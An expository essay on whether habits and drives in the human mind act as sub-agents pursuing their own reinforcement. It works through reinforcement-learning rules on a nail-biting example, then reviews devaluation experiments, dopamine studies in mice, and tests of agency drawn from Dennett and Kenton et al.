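# Whether human motivation contains sub-agents that pursue their own reinforcement

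## What would it mean for a part of the mind to pursue its own reinforcement?

Some habits, cravings and memories persist in people who would rather be without them. Psychologists usually explain this by reinforcement, which is any process that makes a behaviour, thought or memory more likely to recur because of what followed it. Reinforcement need not involve pleasure, and the behaviour need not aim at recurring. A more ambitious explanation is that the mind contains sub-agents, which are parts that select actions to achieve their own ends, and that some of these parts act to keep themselves strong. Both explanations can fit the same persistent habit, so we need to specify carefully what evidence would distinguish them.

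Nail-biting is a convenient example. *Onychophagia in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* (Pellegrini, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it affects 20–30% of people, and describes a typical course in which tension rises, the person bites, and relief or gratification follows. *Prevalence of body-focused repetitive behaviors among the general population of Saudi Arabia* (2026) surveyed people about such habits, and 124 participants (16.8%) reported biting their nails. About four in five of them had done so for more than a year, and just over half reported injuries. Someone who has resolved to leave a sore thumbnail alone may find it between their teeth again during a difficult phone call. We might naturally say that the habit got its way. Whether that is more than a figure of speech depends on how the habit formed.

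### How reinforcement works

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the standard account its classic form in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), as the law of effect. An animal may make several responses to the same situation. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of them, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

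Rewards reinforce an action more strongly when they follow it quickly. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button. The cat would learn fastest in the box with the shortest delay and almost certainly never in the one with the longest. Similarly, nail-biting brings relief within seconds and an infected cuticle only days later, so the relief reinforces the habit more than the infection discourages it.

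By a satisfying state, Thorndike meant one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. He needed a behavioural definition because, as he pointed out, many animals find harmful conditions satisfying. The definition would make the law circular if the only evidence that relief satisfies were that the biting persists. The law is not circular when there is separate evidence, for instance that the same person also seeks relief from tension in other ways.

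Thorndike also rejected the idea that a need helps to create the act that meets it. An animal in difficulty responds with whatever its inherited nature and past learning have connected to that kind of difficulty. If one of those responses ends the difficulty, the relief strengthens that connection. So tension prompts the bite and relief strengthens the link between them, and at no point does anything in the process have to look ahead to the relief. (He added a law of exercise, under which repetition also strengthens a response.)

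Later theorists put the idea into numbers. Write V for the value of an action, which is the reward a learner expects from it, and r for the reward that actually follows. The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learner uses it to correct the expectation:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that each trial corrects. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind for conditioning in 1972.

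Suppose that biting always brings relief worth r = 1, that the person begins with no expectation of relief (V = 0), and that α = 0.1. The prediction error on the first bite is 1, which raises V to 0.1. On the second bite it is 0.9, which raises V to 0.19, and the third bite raises V to 0.271. Each bite closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n bites V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after ten bites and 0.90 after twenty-two. If relief stopped after the tenth bite, r would be 0 and every error would be negative. Ten unrewarded bites would lower V from 0.65 to about 0.23. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

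To turn expectations into actions, a learner also needs a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on the computational side of the subject, describes a policy as a mapping from perceived situations to actions. A simple policy is to take the action with the highest value. If biting has a value of 0.65 when tension rises and sitting still has a value of 0.2, a person following this policy bites.

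Sutton and Barto use "value" for the total reward a learner can expect over the long run, which allows learning at moments when no reward arrives. Their example is a program that learns noughts and crosses. It gets no reward for a promising position mid-game, but it moves the value of each position a fraction of the way toward the value of the position that followed. Over many games, the value of a win spreads back to the positions that led to it. A situation can therefore come to have a high value even if no reward ever arrives in it.

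The activity of some dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected, at their usual rate when it is as expected, and less when an expected reward fails to come. On this hypothesis, dopamine is a teaching signal that adjusts values and policies, not a measure of pleasure.

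### Selected by reinforcement, or pursuing it

The learning rule updates V using only the reward that came and the expectation that preceded it. It takes no account of V's future, and it raises V whether or not a higher V is useful to anyone. After ten bites the habit is strong because relief followed biting, and it did nothing in order to become strong. Natural selection similarly multiplies a gene because of its effects on the bodies that carry it, without the gene wanting copies. A habit can likewise be *selected by reinforcement*, meaning that it is present because past reinforcement strengthened it, whether or not it aims at anything. *Pursuing reinforcement* is a much stronger property. A process that pursued reinforcement would act to bring about its own strengthening, and would act differently when the route to that strengthening changed.

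Sutton and Barto mention a family of computer methods that makes the difference clear. The programmer tries many fixed policies, keeps the ones that collect the most reward, and carries them into the next round with random variations. The survivors may be extremely good at collecting reward, but none of them learns during its run or needs any information about the selection that preserved it.

Sutton and Barto also describe maximising total reward as a learning agent's sole objective, but this is the objective of the learner as a whole. Each response the learner acquires need not share it, just as each of a firm's filing procedures need not aim at profit. Researchers in AI safety similarly distinguish a system that reward has shaped from one that seeks reward.

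A part of the mind might also have a real aim other than its own strengthening, a possibility that talk of habits that "want" to survive tends to obscure. Suppose chewing gum relieves a nail-biter's tension faster than biting does. A part that aimed at relief would switch to gum, and the biting response would get no more reinforcement. Only a part that aimed at keeping the biting response strong would be pursuing its own reinforcement, and it would steer the person away from gum or toward situations where only biting helps. In ordinary life, biting both relieves tension and strengthens the biting response, so no amount of watching someone bite their nails can settle which of these descriptions is correct.

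Thorndike came close to a theory of sub-agents. He noticed that animals welcome many things that harm them, and suggested that these things do not harm the neurones at the time. He thought people learn bad habits such as morphine addiction because the interests of the body do not fully match the temporary interest of its "ruling class", the neurones. His provisional hypothesis was that a neurone keeps a connection close when this helps its other life processes, such as absorbing food, and weakens the connection when it hinders them. On this account each neurone follows one fixed rule that serves the upkeep of the cell, which is less than the phrase "ruling class" suggests, namely small agents with ends of their own. Stronger connections are at most a means to that upkeep. Even if Thorndike had been right about the cells, he would not have shown that a habit works for its own survival.

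### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a process that reinforcement has selected from one that pursues it:

- The signal test: does the process have its own learning signal, apart from whatever trains the rest of the person?
- The influence test: does it act on the conditions of its own strengthening?
- The cost test: does it do so at a cost to the person's other ends?
- The route test: does it change course when the route to strengthening changes?

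No result on any of them shows whether such a part is conscious, or whether it can fare well or badly.

The signal test matters because parts that learn from one shared signal will tend to converge on the same ends. A component can coherently have a signal of its own. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that monitors the charge of a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. This agent's environment includes the rest of the robot as well as the outside world. If its reward depended only on the charge level, it could learn to send the robot back to the charger regardless of what other work remained. But a separate signal explains only how a part could come to have different ends, because reward might train the part without becoming something it aims at.

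A process can meet the influence test without aiming at anything. If biting a nail leaves a rough edge, and the rough edge prompts another bite, then biting helps create the occasions on which relief will strengthen the habit. Similarly, a fire dries the wood beside it, which helps it spread, but this involves no planning.

Harm to the person is even easier to find. More than half the nail-biters in the Saudi survey reported injuries, but a decision rule that gives much more weight to relief now than to infection next week would produce injuries without any sub-agent working against the person. Inner conflict in general may also have a simpler explanation. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how training might produce several agents within one system, leaves open whether human brains contain any. One commenter on it points out that nobody can hold a whole future in mind at once.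 The same outcome may attract a person when they attend to one aspect of it and repel them when they attend to another. Talk of "sub-agents" may then only personify conflicting preferences. The test for harm still rules out the uninteresting case in which the supposed sub-agent and the person want the same thing.

We therefore have to rely mostly on the route test, which has the firmest theoretical basis of the four. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example of an agent is a mouse on an icy grid of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75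 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the figures swap, and the mouse should switch to going left once it learns of the change, which is why it counts as an agent.

The formal method also separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the agent's behaviour still tracks it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was, which shows that position mattered only as a means. The same test would, in principle, resolve the chewing gum case. The experimenter would break the link between relief and strengthening and see whether the part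 still tracked relief. If it did, relief was its end, but if it abandoned relief for whatever now strengthened it, it was pursuing reinforcement.

It can be hard to decide where to draw the boundary of an agent, a problem Kenton and colleagues face with the thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most artificial learners, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy, frozen after training, is not.

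A habit that persists when its circumstances change, and gives way only after many new trials, looks much like the frozen policy. The learning process that produced it, or the person as a whole, adapts, rather than the habit itself. The route test therefore has to be somewhat stricter here than in the original definition, which allows the mouse to discover the change by repeated trials. Otherwise every response that reinforcement can retrain would count as pursuing reinforcement. A habit itself passes only if it redirects behaviour once information about the new route is available, before fresh reinforcement reshapes it. Slow retraining can more plausibly count as a part's own adaptation if the part has a separate learning process, which is one reason to ask about the signal as well.

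Part of a learner can also qualify as an agent more easily than the word suggests. In an actor–critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as aiming at a high rating from the critic, and the critic as aiming at a small squared error between its prediction and the reward. Their method finds two agents when the actor and critic are represented separately, but only one when the same system is described more coarsely. Neither of the two aims at its own strengthening, so finding agents of this kind in a brain would not by itself support the bolder explanation of bad habits. The method can also miss agents, since it assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to one agent when they share a single goal.

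### Agency as useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not have been troubled that the answer varies with the description. Taking what he called the intentional stance toward a thing means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, with no further inner fact required. He applied the strategy to people and clams, and noted that it works a little even for lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best path to ground.

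Dennett argued that although we are free to choose a stance, how well it predicts is an objective matter, so nail-biting does not contain a sub-agent merely because someone describes it that way. His example was a lectern, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wishing to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but it adds nothing because everyone knew that already. Saying "the habit wants to be repeated" also adds nothing if it predicts only more biting, because the learning rule already predicts that. It would start to add something if it predicted behaviour that the rule does not, such as avoidance of the gum.

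Dennett and Kenton's group nearly agree about more complex systems. Dennett imagined giving a thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. He said it would register a change in its environment and respond with a suitable new internal state. The two sides disagree about the simple thermostat, to which Dennett was willing to attribute a few minimal beliefs.

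Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, thought this too permissive. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposed a "unity condition", under which attributing a want is legitimate only when the want unites episodes that no single trigger or mechanism would unite. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water, the chemical explains the behaviour and a desire for food adds nothing. If it gets food by many different movements, in surroundings that share only the availability of food, then the desire is what unites the episodes. This seems the better standard for parts of a mind, because the temptation to personify them is strong and the supposed agent cannot be isolated and examined. Biting in response to tension, with the same movement each time, resembles the tentacle-waving. The case for a sub-agent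 would need behaviour as varied as dodging the gum, picking a quarrel that brings the tension back and forgetting to buy the bitter varnish, with nothing in common except that each keeps the biting strong.

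## Can a habit strengthen itself without reward?

In the learning rule described above, nail-biting grows stronger because relief follows it. Some psychologists think that once a habit is established, each repetition makes the next one more likely, whatever follows it. This is the closest thing in the psychology of habit to a behaviour that keeps itself going, though it is not strictly reinforcement, which depends on what follows a behaviour. The process does not require a habit to aim at getting stronger. The evidence for it is good in mice and weaker in people.

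### The devaluation test

To study habits, psychologists have to separate them from actions that an animal performs because it wants the result. Scientific American's *Should Habits or Goals Direct Your Life?* describes the standard test, which Anthony Dickinson, Christopher Adams and colleagues developed in the early 1980s. The experimenters trained a rat to press a lever for food. They then gave it the same food in a cage without a lever and made it ill whenever it ate. Finally, they returned the rat to the lever and recorded whether it pressed, without giving it any food.

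Because the food was paired with illness in a different cage, the rat never became ill after pressing the lever, so illness could not have weakened pressing directly. Food was withheld at the end so that the rat could not learn afresh that pressing now led to something nasty. The rat could therefore cut back only by combining two facts it had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food brings illness. Rats with moderate training did cut back, which Dickinson's group called goal-directed behaviour, while rats with extensive training kept pressing, which the group called habitual.

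A related test, contingency degradation, keeps the food the same but weakens its link to the lever, for instance by delivering food whether or not the rat presses. A rat that presses to get food should then press less.

In both tests, behavior counts as a habit if it doesn't change. This is a weakness, because an animal that still liked the food, or had not noticed that conditions had changed, would also behave as before.

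### Stored value or bare repetition?

One explanation is that the overtrained rat relies on a stored value. During training, prediction errors raise the value of pressing, which is stored as a single number with no record of which food produced it. When the food later makes the rat ill in another cage, the rat is not pressing, so no prediction error lowers the number. Computer scientists call this model-free learning, because the learner does not use a model of where its actions lead. A model-based learner works out the consequences when it chooses, so it would take the illness into account.

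Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that habits are model-free, goal-directed actions are model-based, and the system with the more certain estimates controls behaviour. Other versions of the stored-value account use different rules for which system takes control. In the model from *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, behaviour stays goal-directed even after long training if the two available outcomes are almost equally good, and becomes habitual if one is clearly better.

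Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, took value out of the habit altogether. Their habit system keeps a strength, H, for each action in each situation. Whenever the situation arises and the animal acts, the strengths change as follows:

H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action the animal took

H ← H + α(0 − H) for every other action

This rule has the same form as the rule for learning from reward, except that the 1 means only that the action occurred. The difference 1 − H is large when the action was unexpected in that situation and small when it was routine, so researchers call it an action prediction error.

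Suppose that α = 0.05 and that someone who has never bitten their nails starts doing so during phone calls. The first bite raises H from 0 to 0.05 and the second raises it to 0.0975. After n repetitions H = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.40 after ten bites and about 0.92 after fifty. The calculation doesn't include relief, so ten more bites without relief would still strengthen the habit slightly, whereas under the reward rule such bites lowered the value of biting. The habit weakens when the person does something else in the same situation. If they squeezed a rubber ball instead of biting during the next twenty calls, the strength of biting would fall from 0.92 to 0.33.

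The two accounts therefore imply different treatments. If habits are stored values, removing the relief should be enough to end the biting. If they come from repetition, removing the relief helps only when it leads the person to stop biting, and the surest method is to replace biting with another response.

A habit of this kind also needs something else to start it. In the model, a goal-directed system estimates the reward from each action and favours the better ones. The habit system then counts every action the animal takes, including those that goal-directed choice produced. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* as a way for behaviour to pass from one system to the other. Someone who repeatedly chooses to bite for relief is training a response that may later continue without the relief.

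The two systems share control through a weighted sum. Leaving out some scaling constants, each action receives a score

D = wH + (1 − w)G

where G is the goal-directed estimate of the action's value and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on habit. Actions with higher scores are more likely. Suppose the person now thinks chewing gum (G = 0.8) much better than biting (G = 0.2), but has a strong biting habit (H = 0.92) and no gum habit (H = 0). With w = 0.3, gum scores 0.56 and biting about 0.42, so gum usually wins. With w = 0.5, biting scores 0.56 and gum only 0.40. The person's opinion of biting is the same in both cases.

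The weight on a habit rises as the habit grows stronger. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that some theories in which an inner controller sets this weight face a regress, since something would have to control the controller. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, model conflict between habit and goal without such a controller. In their model, both feed into a single decision as it builds up over time.

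The repetition model reproduces the main findings from animals: habits grow with overtraining and persist after devaluation or a weakened contingency. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat recent choices regardless of how they turned out. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also offer anatomical evidence against the view that habits are model-free values. Silencing parts of the brain separates habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly, but model-free and model-based learning seem to use largely the same circuits, mostly the ones that goal-directed behaviour depends on.

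But a habit driven by a stored value would also persist after devaluation, so the classic test cannot decide between the accounts. In mixed theories, such as the one Pauli illustrates in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, repetition and reward both strengthen a habit. Stronger evidence would be a teaching signal in the brain that tracks actions but not reward, or a preference that grows in people who are never rewarded for it.

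### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which triggered a burst of overlapping tones. One side port gave a reward if most of the tones were low (5–10 kHz), and the other did if most were high (20–40 kHz). The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. They recorded from the ventral striatum in seven mice and from the tail, at the rear of the striatum, in ten.

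In the ventral striatum, dopamine tracked reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to the outcome. The tones had no detectable effect when the researchers played them at other times.

The tail signal followed movement and might have reflected only that, so the team checked whether its size depended on how predictable the movement was. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound, and changes in their speed or turning angle did not account for this. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the team replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise, the same turn produced a larger signal in the six mice they tested. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

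The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice left the central port. Over the session, the mice became more likely to turn toward the opposite side. The effect was significant at both light levels (p = 0.018 in ten mice at the lower level and p < 0.001 in seven at the higher). Stimulation did not bias the choice on the same trial, which suggests that the dopamine reinforced the response rather than directly causing it. Triggering dopamine in the tail when the outcome arrived, or in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice, had no such effect.

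Mice could learn without this system, but less well. Destroying the tail before training in eleven mice slowed their learning and lowered their best performance, compared with ten controls. Removing only its dopamine supply did the same. In a computer model, a controller that learned only from action prediction errors could not master the task. It began by choosing left and right equally often, so it kept repeating that pattern. A controller that learned from reward succeeded by itself, and the two together learned fastest. The results in mice were consistent with the model. Silencing cells in the tail had little effect early in training, and a reliable, growing effect only once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

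So repetition can strengthen behaviour in mice through a signal that does not carry reward, though reward determines what the mice repeat in the first place. However, Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose signals did respond to reward, because they judged that the recording fibres had missed the tail of the striatum. They used imaging to check this in six of the eight. Learning to turn left at a sound is also not yet a habit by the standard of the devaluation test. Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding* reports that the team went on to test whether disrupting the signal prevents habits from forming.

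### Habits in people

The best-known human version of the devaluation test took place in a cinema. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave some of the audience fresh popcorn and others stale popcorn. As Scientific American recounts, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate the stale popcorn too, while the others ate less of it. When the researchers served stale popcorn in a different room, the regular eaters also ate less, which suggests that the cinema had been triggering the eating, rather than a greater liking for popcorn. We can't tell from the study what built the habit, because years of cinema visits supply both repetition and pleasant popcorn.

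Creating a new habit in the laboratory has proved much harder. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to succeed with a task similar to the one used with rats. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), participants learned to press keys when they saw certain abstract images to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

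Other laboratories could not reproduce this. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures in experiments run between 2011 and 2016, two of them with Tricomi's own task. A multi-site study by Pool and colleagues also found no effect of extra training, and neither did a replication by Gera and colleagues that used a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. In 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported three preregistered experiments with the other classic test, in which key presses begin to reduce the chance of reward. People with three days of training cut back on pressing just as much as people with less.

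In Pool's and Gera's studies, most participants in both training groups did not press less after eating their fill. The two teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that one day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought it more likely that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, and tested this by replacing the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money. After training, a message devalued one of the two by announcing that collecting it would now cost participants money. Of the 107 people analysed, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped pressing for the devalued treasure. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who kept pressing, some of whom had misunderstood the message. When Vázquez-Millán's team reanalysed Pool's and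 Gera's data, they also found that whether people kept pressing depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

This seems a better explanation than habits that reach full strength in a day. If practice strengthens habits gradually, three days of practice should produce a stronger habit than one. Eder and Dignath's review also supports this explanation, since weak devaluation often left responses to learned cues intact, while strong, complete devaluation disrupted them. Some papers, including *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, report success in inducing habits, but the classic method has a poor record.

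People in these experiments may have formed habits and then overridden them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had participants practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changed some of the pairings. Participants often gave the old response when they had to answer very quickly, but gave the new one when they had more time to prepare. On this view, a habit can be ready within a few hundred milliseconds even in someone who nearly always corrects it, and a test without time pressure will miss it. But reward may have built these responses too, so speed alone does not show that a habit is free of value.

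In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the repetition model more directly, with 213 participants in each main analysis. In one task, a frame appeared around one of two abstract figures and participants had to select that figure within half a second. They earned nothing, and the feedback was the same for either choice. For one pair, the frame appeared around the same figure 80% of the time, over 600 trials in five days. When participants could then choose freely, they tended to pick figures they had selected more often. The effect was small (b = 0.144, p = 0.039), with an increase of one standard deviation in past frequency raising the odds of choosing a figure by about 15%. Repetition did not significantly affect how fast participants responded or how much they liked the figures.

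A second task included rewards, but gave people more practice at choosing some symbols than others of equal value. Frequency again affected later choices and this time also made them faster, although value affected choice about ten times as strongly (b = 2.258 against 0.222). In the planned comparison of computer models, however, a model with reward learning alone did better than one that added a count of past choices. Only a later, exploratory model that forced the two influences to trade off against each other fitted almost everyone better.

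Overall, this is modest evidence that repetition alone can shift human choices. It would be stronger if different measures of habit agreed, but Nebe and colleagues gave participants tests from six habit tasks, including devaluation and contingency degradation, and found almost no correlation among them. A person who looks habit-prone in one task may look flexible in the next, so it is doubtful that all these experiments measure the same thing.

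### How people use past rewards

Both accounts of habit usually assume that something like the simple reward rule guides the rest of behaviour. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, tested this assumption on 862 people. Participants chose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and these values drifted over each 150-trial block.

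The best conventional model combined a running value for each option, gradual forgetting, and a separate tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a flexible neural network given the whole history correctly predicted 68.3%.

To find out what the conventional model was missing, the researchers replaced its parts with small neural networks, a few at a time. They first let the update rule take any mathematical form, but still gave it only the latest reward and the previous value. Accuracy barely improved (to 60.8%), and the network learned a rule close to the original linear one. Letting the update also depend on the values of the other options raised accuracy to 65.4%. Giving the model a rich memory of past rewards and actions raised it to 68.3%, as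 good as the unrestricted network. The conventional model therefore fell short because it stores a single number for each option, which leaves out much of the information people use.

The successful model calculates the chosen option's value from the latest reward and a memory that tracks recent and longer-term rewards separately, rather than building that value up gradually from prediction errors. The same 70 points can therefore count for more or less depending on earlier rewards. The simple reward rule is thus at best a rough summary of human choice, even in the kind of task where psychologists usually use it.

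Like the conventional model, the best model processed rewards and past actions separately and added the results, and removing that restriction did not improve its predictions. This fits the idea that what people have done affects what they do next independently of what they gained. But the action part of the model had its own flexible memory, so it could learn patterns much richer than Miller's rule. Lasting habits are also unlikely to form in a task where rewards constantly change. The result is therefore stronger evidence against simple reward learning than for habits driven by repetition.

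Anne Collins, a researcher on human learning, argued in a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) that much of what looks like learning from reward comes from two other processes. Working memory, which is fast but holds only a few items, keeps track of what turned out well. A slower associative process links situations to actions regardless of the outcome. Together they can resemble a value learner without calculating any values. If Collins is right, repetition plays a large part even in behaviour that seems to follow reward closely.

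### What keeps repetition from running away

If doing something makes us more likely to do it again, a habit could grow until it crowds out everything else. The update rule puts one limit on this growth, because each repetition adds less than the one before. In the nail-biting example, the first bite adds 0.05 to the habit's strength and the fiftieth adds only about 0.004. No number of repetitions can take the habit's strength above 1.

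Habit strength, H, also falls when the person acts differently. If a person performs an action on a fraction p of the occasions when a situation arises, the average change in H is α(p − H), so H drifts toward p. Someone who bites during 30% of phone calls will end up with a strength near 0.3, however many years this goes on. In this sense, habit strength is mainly a record of how often the person has recently performed the action in that situation.

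Feedback arises because H also affects p. If habit alone governed behaviour and the person performed each action exactly as often as its strength implied, p would equal H and the average change would be zero, though a run of chance repetitions could still raise H. Suppose instead that an action with a strength of 0.6 occurs 70% of the time, because people tend to choose the stronger option more often than its strength implies. Then H rises by an average of 0.005 per occasion (0.05 × 0.1), which makes the action more frequent still. The habit strengthens itself in this case until its strength matches the action's frequency.

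In practice, the goal-directed system limits how far a habit can strengthen itself. Miller and colleagues simulated a learner for which action A paid off half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, they swapped the payoffs. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was now better, while the habit system still favoured A. As the learner's rewards fell below what goal-directed choice could earn, the weight shifted back toward goal-directed control. The learner began to choose B more often, and the habit system came to favour B only after the learner was choosing it consistently. A habit can therefore persist long after it stops being useful, but in this model it does not act to prevent its own replacement.

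Some habits last without reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that associations in the primate counterpart of the striatum's tail survive for more than 100 days without reinforcement. This is consistent with the update rule, since H changes only when the situation arises. A popcorn habit would stay just as strong while a person avoided the cinema, but would weaken if they went and ate nothing.

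### Does such a habit pursue anything?

A habit that grows by repetition does well on three of the four tests. It has a distinct learning signal, at least in mice, which tracks something other than reward. It directly influences the conditions of its own strengthening, because it becomes stronger each time it occurs. It can also do this to the person's detriment, since they may be eating popcorn that they would not choose on reflection.

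Strengthening itself in this way does not give a habit a goal. The signal registers whatever the animal does in a situation, including actions it chose in pursuit of a goal, and strengthens a rival response as readily as the existing one. If someone starts squeezing a rubber ball during phone calls, the process that once strengthened biting now strengthens squeezing and weakens biting. A sub-agent devoted to biting would need some way to resist that change, and the update rule contains none.

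The comparison with an agent fails on the route test. A biting habit that pursued its own strength would steer the person toward phone calls, or find new occasions for biting once the old ones had gone. In the model, H affects behaviour only when its situation is already present, and the calculation doesn't include H's future value. The cinema study fits the model. Stale popcorn in another room gave regular eaters an opportunity to repeat the habit, but they ate less of it.

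Two control experiments by Greenstreet and colleagues come close to testing this directly. In one, they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum when a mouse was in a particular place, so it could get more by staying there. The mice neither sought out the place nor avoided it. In the other, mice could choose freely between ports. Stimulating the tail did not draw them to the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating the ventral striatum did. So although dopamine in the tail strengthened the mice's response to a sound, they did not change where they went in order to get it.

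## Does the brain learn from one reward signal or from several?

The repetition signal in the mouse striatum does not track reward, so it does not give a habit a goal. Hunger and thirst look like better candidates for sub-agents, because food would satisfy one and water the other. Each would also have its own reinforcement signal if relief from hunger trained one part of the brain and relief from thirst trained another.

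An animal choosing between food and water needs some way to compare them, and it may put them on one scale at that moment even if it learned about them separately. Much of the argument over whether the brain has a "common currency" is about choice rather than learning, so it bears on sub-agents less directly than it seems to.

### A common currency

Economists often model people as if they converted every option into a single measure of value. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that the brain does something close to this. They combined data from thirteen brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked the value people placed on different kinds of reward. An area like that could let someone compare a sandwich with five dollars without a special rule for trading one for the other.

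In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against a common currency. Neurons that become more active as value rises may be tracking something that rises with it, such as attention. Choosing also does not require assigning a value to each option. People often use rules of thumb, and an animal can learn a policy directly, so that it knows what to do in a situation but not what the action is worth.

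Even if Hayden and Niv are right, a single reward signal might train all of an animal's policies. And even if Levy and Glimcher are right, the values that converge in the prefrontal cortex might come from separate learners. We therefore have to look at the teaching signals, and most of the evidence on them is about dopamine.

### Dopamine and different needs

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of mice that had gone without water overnight. While the mice drank, 22% of the neurons became more active in time with their licking. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone and water was reaching the blood, 39% became active. A salty drink that dehydrates mice produced only the early response, while water delivered straight to the stomach produced the late one.

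Liquid food in the stomach also activated some dopamine neurons, but a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water at the same stage of digestion. Food in the gut triggered dopamine release in only one of the seven brain sites the team monitored, the basolateral amygdala, while water triggered it in several.

To test whether mice learn from the late activity, the researchers gave them two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one sent water to the stomach, and each lick of the other sent saline. The mice came to prefer the flavour that came with water. When the researchers removed the bottle after ten minutes of drinking and then silenced the dopamine neurons, the mice did not learn the preference. However, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in general, not just those that responded to water. The experiment therefore shows that mice need the late activity to learn which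 drink rehydrates them, but not whether thirst has its own teaching signal.

Newer work from the same laboratory suggests much more sharing. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. In thirsty mice, 62% of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in hungry mice 72% did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. The size of the response changed with the animal's need, with hungry mice showing a larger response to the food tone and thirsty mice to the water tone. Artificially activating hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed mice increased the response to the food tone and left the response to the water tone unchanged.

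The two studies are compatible because one concerns the slow effects of food and water inside the body and the other quick responses to sounds. Together they suggest that hunger and thirst have partly separate inputs to the dopamine system but largely share it when the animal responds to cues.

Dopamine neurons also differ in ways unrelated to need. Lee and colleagues (2024) analyzed recordings from mice that ran down a virtual corridor, saw towers on either side, and earned a reward by turning toward the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to its viewing angle or to towers on one side. When the reward came, most of the neurons responded similarly.

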